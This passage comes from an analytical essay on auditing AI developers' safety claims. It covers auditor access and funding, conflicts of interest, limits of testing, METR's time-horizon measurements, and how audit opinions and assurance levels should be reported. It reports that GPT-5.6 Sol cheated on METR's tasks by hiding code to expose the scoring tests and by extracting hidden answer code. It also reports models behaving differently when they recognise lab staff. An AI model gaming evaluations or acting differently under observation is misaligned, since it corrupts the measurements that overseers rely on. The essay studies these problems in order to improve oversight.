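These contracts don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches it without OpenAI's approval. An auditor under this rule couldn't protect a nervous source by interviewing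 20 people, because OpenAI would know which one had made the approach.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a follow-up with broader access in early 2027. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a compliance auditor would most want to know. A developer that cites such assessments as evidence of compliance is citing work that did not examine it.

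### Who pays

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers have given it access to models and tokens, in effect computing credits. It is funded by donations. CNBC reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Transluce also takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace and devices.

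This removes the fear of losing a fee but not the fear of losing access, which may matter more to an organisation whose reputation depends on seeing what others can't. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report shows this pressure arising even when no money changes hands. Free computing is a smaller worry, because donors could replace it but not the right to examine an unreleased model.

Commercial firms have a more familiar conflict of interest. Anthropic chooses and pays Faculty, much as a company chooses and pays its financial auditor, and Accenture may hope to win other work from Anthropic. Goodfire also sells its technology, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. According to thezvi, Goodfire was reported to have turned OpenAI down, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI controls it. Still, a company that gives its findings mainly to the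 client's own researchers looks more like a contractor than an auditor.

A fee can also improve an audit. Donor-funded evaluators choose subjects that interest them and their donors. METR, one such evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The same controls need checking every year at every large developer, and donors are unlikely to fund this dull work indefinitely.

### Other ways to choose and pay an auditor

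Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come from pooled or government sources. In a pooled system, each developer pays by a fixed formula and loses control of the money, so it can't withhold a fee after a bad report. But if developers ran the pool, they could quietly stop giving work to the strictest evaluators, so its managers need to be independent too. As an illustration, if developers with combined revenue of $200 billion paid 0.05% of it, the pool would have $100 million a year, enough for about 330 evaluators at $300,000 each, including overheads.

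Even if the money is pooled, someone still has to pick the auditor. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a developer that chooses its own auditor can hire that one every year. Under random assignment, it would have a one-in-five chance of getting that evaluator each year. The Gujarat experiment supports random assignment when it is combined with central payment and repeat measurements. AI has few competent evaluators, and a team that specialises in biological weapons may be useless for examining a training run. A regulator could therefore list the evaluators qualified for a particular job and then draw one at random.

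The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the federal bill that would create these organisations, so it is defending its own design. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and a regulator can revoke the licences of dishonest ones. But if developers still choose among the licence holders and pay them directly, evaluators could still depend on them for revenue and go easy on them.

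Insurers have a different reason to want the truth, since they pay if a safeguard fails. An insurer could choose the auditor and charge developers more if their filters are weak. This should work best for frequent, moderate losses such as leaked customer data, because the insurer can soon judge the audits by the claims it receives. It works less well for catastrophes, because insurers' losses are capped. If a policy pays at most $100 million and an accident causes $10 billion in damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $9.9 billion. An insurer also has no duty to publish its auditor's findings, and may prefer to keep useful information from rivals.

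The best evidence supports having a regulator assign the auditor, with the fee paid from a pool, but no American state has passed the law this requires. Even in Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor. Until such a law exists, an auditor can remove some of the pressure by fixing the fee in advance, collecting most of it before the developer sees a draft, and refusing other work from the developer for a couple of years. The audit report should state the fee, the value of any free computing, and the share of the auditor's income that comes from the developer.

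## What an audit cannot settle, and how the report should say so

With good access and a fair contract, an auditor can find out whether the hypothetical chatbot developer tested its filter last March, because the tests would have left records. But a claim such as "catastrophic risk from our models is low" is partly a forecast about events that haven't happened yet, so an auditor can check only the facts it is based on.

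Developers often combine a fact and a forecast in one sentence, such as "We tested the model thoroughly and it is safe to release," and a signature underneath seems to cover both. To separate them, the auditor can ask whether a record contradicting the claim could already exist on the day of signing. For example, a log could already show that nobody ran the tests, but no record could show that a customer will misuse the model after release.

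### Why tests fall short of a forecast

Attackers may do something that no tester tried. Suppose the auditor sends the biological-weapons filter single requests in English and it blocks them all. An attacker might still get an answer by spreading one request over ten conversations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make results informative about anything outside the settings tested. Short deadlines add to the problem. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

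An auditor can also test one thing carefully and draw a conclusion about another, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, the public chatbot may have good safeguards while the developer's staff use an unreleased model with wider permissions and no filter, or an engineer may relax the filter's settings the day after the test. In both cases the auditor's finding is true of the chatbot as tested, but a reader would be wrong to treat it as a finding about the company.

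Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI companies' employees more cautiously and after longer reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't easily see when it happens. An auditor's requests probably look a lot like a lab employee's, so the auditor may see better behaviour than the public does.

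Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models show no sign of detecting a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors need both samples of real use, to find out how a model behaves now, and tests designed to look for dangers that haven't arisen yet.

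The system may also change soon after the audit. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, it would train half a dozen models or more before a one-year audit opinion expired.

Finally, nobody has agreed on what "low" means. California's law defines how large a catastrophe must be but sets no acceptable probability. Two honest auditors could both estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and disagree about whether that is low. The probability is also hard to estimate. A model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have a 95% chance of getting through its first six months without causing one, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the risk is low.

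### GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring rule. METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

METR first records how long people take to do each task in a large set, mostly in software. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

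*chance of success on a task of t hours = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)*

Here *h* is the time horizon and *k* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol complicated this by cheating. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

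Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. (These numbers are invented, and *k* is set to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.) The same results give three different horizons, depending on how the auditor scores the cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40% and the formula gives a horizon of 20 hours. If the auditor discards the cheated tasks, the rate is four out of six and the horizon is 60 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is 120 hours.

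METR obtained an even wider spread for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, which left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

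Each scoring rule is reasonable. A model that breaks the rules hasn't shown that it can do the task, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly without the shortcut, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. And someone worried about a model escaping its developer's control may care whether it can reach a goal by any means, including breaking the rules. A developer could put "11.3 hours" in a signed statement, and an auditor could confirm that METR had published the number, without either telling readers how much it depends on the scoring rule.

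Even so, METR said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was reasonable, but it depended partly on OpenAI having reported the scores accurately, and a trend is poor evidence against a sudden departure from it, such as the acceleration that METR later found at Anthropic.

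### Capabilities that are harder to measure

Even without cheating, if a model solves almost every task, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its updated set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for this. The time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, that would mean a range of about 5 to 26 hours. This is a blog post whose author had AI write nearly all the code, so an auditor should rerun the analysis before relying on it. If the result holds up, METR's data are better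 evidence about the pace of AI progress than about any one model, which is what a safety attestation usually concerns.

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an account of its latest tests of public models. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving rapidly at some work but were weaker where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

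Computers can score a coding task automatically, but much real work has no answer key. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones, including that they are scored automatically, involve no other AI agents, and have few tight limits on resources. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That is too strong, since a model that can't do a tidy task is unlikely to manage a messy version of it, but a model that does well on tidy tasks may still fail on messy ones.

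OpenAI's internal figures suggest how large the gap may be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks months after METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol came out at 11.3 hours. The size of the gap can't be calculated by subtracting one measurement from the other, because they cover different tasks and OpenAI produced its own figures. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between forecasts and real work is widening.

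Agents that often fail when working alone can still speed up research, though. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them.

### The case for a dated judgement

Evaluators can still give their view of the future. With or without it, the hospital will have to decide whether to renew its contract with the chatbot developer, and the developer will have to decide whether to let its agents work overnight. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat at tasks, they aren't pursuing a very long-term goal.

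Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra security for any model with a time horizon above four hours. The promise applies to GPT-5.6 Sol under all three scoring rules. If the threshold were 40 hours instead, whether the promise applied would depend on how METR treats cheating, but an evaluator could still sensibly advise the developer to add the security while somebody works out a better test.

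The judgement needs a date, because even well-informed people are often wrong about AI's near future. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's best estimate was about two. The judgement also has to name the model it describes. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by December (thezvi, *AI #197*), so METR's June judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol no longer covered OpenAI's best model.

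### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors have standard ways to report how much they could confirm. An unmodified opinion, which American standards call unqualified, means that the auditor got enough evidence and found the claim correct in all material respects. Otherwise, the opinion depends on what went wrong and how much of the claim it affects:

| What went wrong | The problem is important but confined to one part | The problem affects the claim as a whole |
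| --- | --- | --- |
| The auditor found that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the necessary evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests in the five languages it supports. If the auditor confirms this for four languages but finds that the filter blocks only 70% in French, the auditor gives a qualified opinion that the claim is right *except for* French. If the filter falls well short in every language, the auditor gives an adverse opinion that the claim is wrong. If the developer withholds all the logs and won't let the auditor run new tests, the auditor disclaims, which means declining to give an opinion and explaining why.

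A disclaimer means the auditor doesn't know whether the filter works, so it isn't a milder form of adverse opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite the international and American audit standards in support. But those standards treat a refusal as missing evidence, which leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. An AI auditor should do the same and name the refused records prominently, so that readers can decide what to infer from the refusal.

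### Four levels of assurance

Readers can see what the auditor concluded from the type of opinion, but they also need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this.

| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Typical length and rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Most of the company's statements, including those about how it trained the model | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable now |
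| AAL-2, moderate | That the areas not sampled resemble those sampled, and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Several months; $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has a completely new way to evade checks or break well-studied cryptography | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

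The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, such as those that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art.

At AAL-1, an evaluator with three weeks of access might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but the evaluator could have missed an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second model that the developer didn't mention. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests, reads records of its decisions, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppy work and selective reporting, but probably not a careful fraud.

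In its autumn assessment at Anthropic, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires, but it studied the pace of research rather than Anthropic's safety practices as a whole. Its 15 or so interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

AAL-3 would require full access to every model, authority to examine any decision, and a reliable account of how the developer used its computing power, so that the auditor could rule out a large secret training run. That account is technically hard to produce. Someone other than the developer would also have to pay the auditor, which probably requires a funding pool that doesn't exist. AAL-4 adds hardware-based proof, surprise inspections and several independent teams, and might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. As of January, the only tests Brundage and colleagues knew of that used secure hardware for evaluations that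 protect both parties were on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

An AAL-4 audit would let an auditor rule out almost any deception by the developer, but both could still be honestly mistaken about how a new model will behave. The assurance level also doesn't indicate whether the findings were favorable. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" should have to publish the auditor's opinion as well.

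### What every report needs

Readers can judge an opinion only if they know what the auditor examined and what the auditor didn't see. Every report on a safety claim should therefore state:

- The scope. The report should name the legal entity, model versions, filter settings, languages, sites and dates, and list the important things left out, such as models that only staff use.
- The evidence the auditor saw and the evidence the developer refused. "We reviewed internal documents" is too vague. "We read 40 of the 212 test logs, chosen at random, and the developer refused our request for October's incident reports" is much better.
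- Any redactions, who asked for them, and whether the conclusion depends on the missing text. METR's Anthropic report is a good model for this.
- Each point on which the auditor relied on the developer's word. If nobody checked the statement "there were no other training runs", it belongs here, next to the name of the person who signed it.
- An expiry date, and the events that end the opinion sooner.

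It also helps to report how settled the auditor's view is. METR disclosed that its understanding of possible obstacles to faster progress at Anthropic had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it wasn't confident in its latest assessment. Readers who know this will treat the finding more cautiously.

The expiry date should depend on how fast the subject changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters, such as who has authority to stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor things that can change daily, such as filter settings. AI auditors haven't agreed on how big a change must be to end an opinion, so the auditor needs to list the changes that would. For the chatbot developer's filter, the list might include a new model version, a lower blocking threshold, a new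 tool for the model, and the discovery that the developer gave the auditor a false answer.

The contract can require the developer to report these events within, say, three working days, and require the auditor to mark the opinion as withdrawn on a public page. If the developer fails to report a change, the expiry date limits how long readers keep relying on the old opinion. A short expiry period would have helped readers of Anthropic's August statement about its early-warning threshold, which METR had put in doubt by November.

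### Three model conclusions

Suppose the invented chatbot developer asks an auditor to examine three claims about 2026. The auditor's conclusions might read as follows, with the full list of evidence elsewhere in the report.

The first claim is that the developer closed departing employees' access to its model weights within 24 hours. Before the work began, the auditor and the developer agreed that the claim would pass if at least 98% of closures were on time and no one used an account after its owner had left.

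> In our opinion, the developer closed departing employees' access to model weights in line with the stated criteria, in all material respects, from 1 January to 31 December 2026. We checked all 180 departures on the payroll. Two closures were late, and nobody used either account in the meantime. We did not examine contractors' accounts, or any account after 31 December.

This is an unmodified opinion with reasonable assurance. The auditor could give it because the claim concerns a fixed period, two separate systems recorded the facts, and the late closures were within the limit. The opinion on 2026 doesn't expire, but by the summer of 2027 it will be weak evidence that the control still works.

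The second claim, "We do not train our models on business customers' data," is harder to confirm because one forgotten file could make it false. The auditor first gets the developer to agree that "training" includes choosing examples and scoring answers, then traces where the data for each training run came from. The auditor also searches the training data for 500 invented sentences that the auditor typed into test accounts in January. This search would catch text that the developer copied, but not text that it had another model rewrite.

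> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing records described here, the developer did not use business customers' text or files to train its models in 2026. We traced the data for 13 of the 14 training runs and found none of our 500 test sentences in it. The developer had deleted the list of sources for the other run, which produced a small model for sorting support emails, so we could not rule out that that run used customers' data. The developer's head of research signed a statement that there were no other runs. The developer's computing bills were consistent with this, but we could have missed a small run.

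The opinion is qualified because the gap is important but affects only one minor model. If the missing list had belonged to the run that produced the chatbot, the auditor would have had to disclaim an opinion. If the auditor had found hospital records in the chatbot's training data, the opinion would have been adverse. A new training run on 2 January 2027 wouldn't make this conclusion false, but customers couldn't rely on it for the newest model.

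The third claim is "Catastrophic risk from our internal use of AI is low."

> We do not express an opinion on this claim. The developer has not defined "low", and it refused our request for October's incident reports. No test available to us could establish how its models will behave in future. In our judgement, which is not an audit opinion, the models that staff were using on 31 December 2026 could not carry out a month-long research project without human help. We base this on six weeks of tests, interviews with 20 employees, and benchmark scores that the developer supplied and we did not reproduce. This judgement lapses on 31 March 2027, or sooner if the developer starts using a new model internally, gives its agents access to more systems, or has a serious incident.

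The first paragraph is a disclaimer. Many financial auditors would refuse to take on a claim with no criteria, and an AI auditor could too. But the developer may publish the claim anyway, and a visible disclaimer at least stops readers from assuming that somebody confirmed it. The second paragraph gives a narrower judgement that a reader can use for three months. That judgement doesn't imply that the risk is low, because models that need human help can still do a great deal of damage.

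The auditor could also persuade the developer to replace the third claim with several that can be checked against records. The auditor might be able to give an unmodified opinion on "Our monitoring software recorded every session in which an agent could change its own code in December", and that would be more useful to a regulator than the auditor's sign-off on the word "low".

Auditors can sometimes refute a forecast they could never have confirmed. If a developer signs the statement "We are confident that our models can't get around our monitoring", but an agent did so in the developer's own October tests, the auditor should give an adverse opinion. The tests don't settle the forecast about next year, but they already contradict the claim about what the models can do.

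The developer will want to put "independently audited" on its trust page whatever the auditor concludes. The contract should allow this only if the page also shows the type of opinion, its date and its expiry date, so that readers don't mistake the third conclusion for the first.
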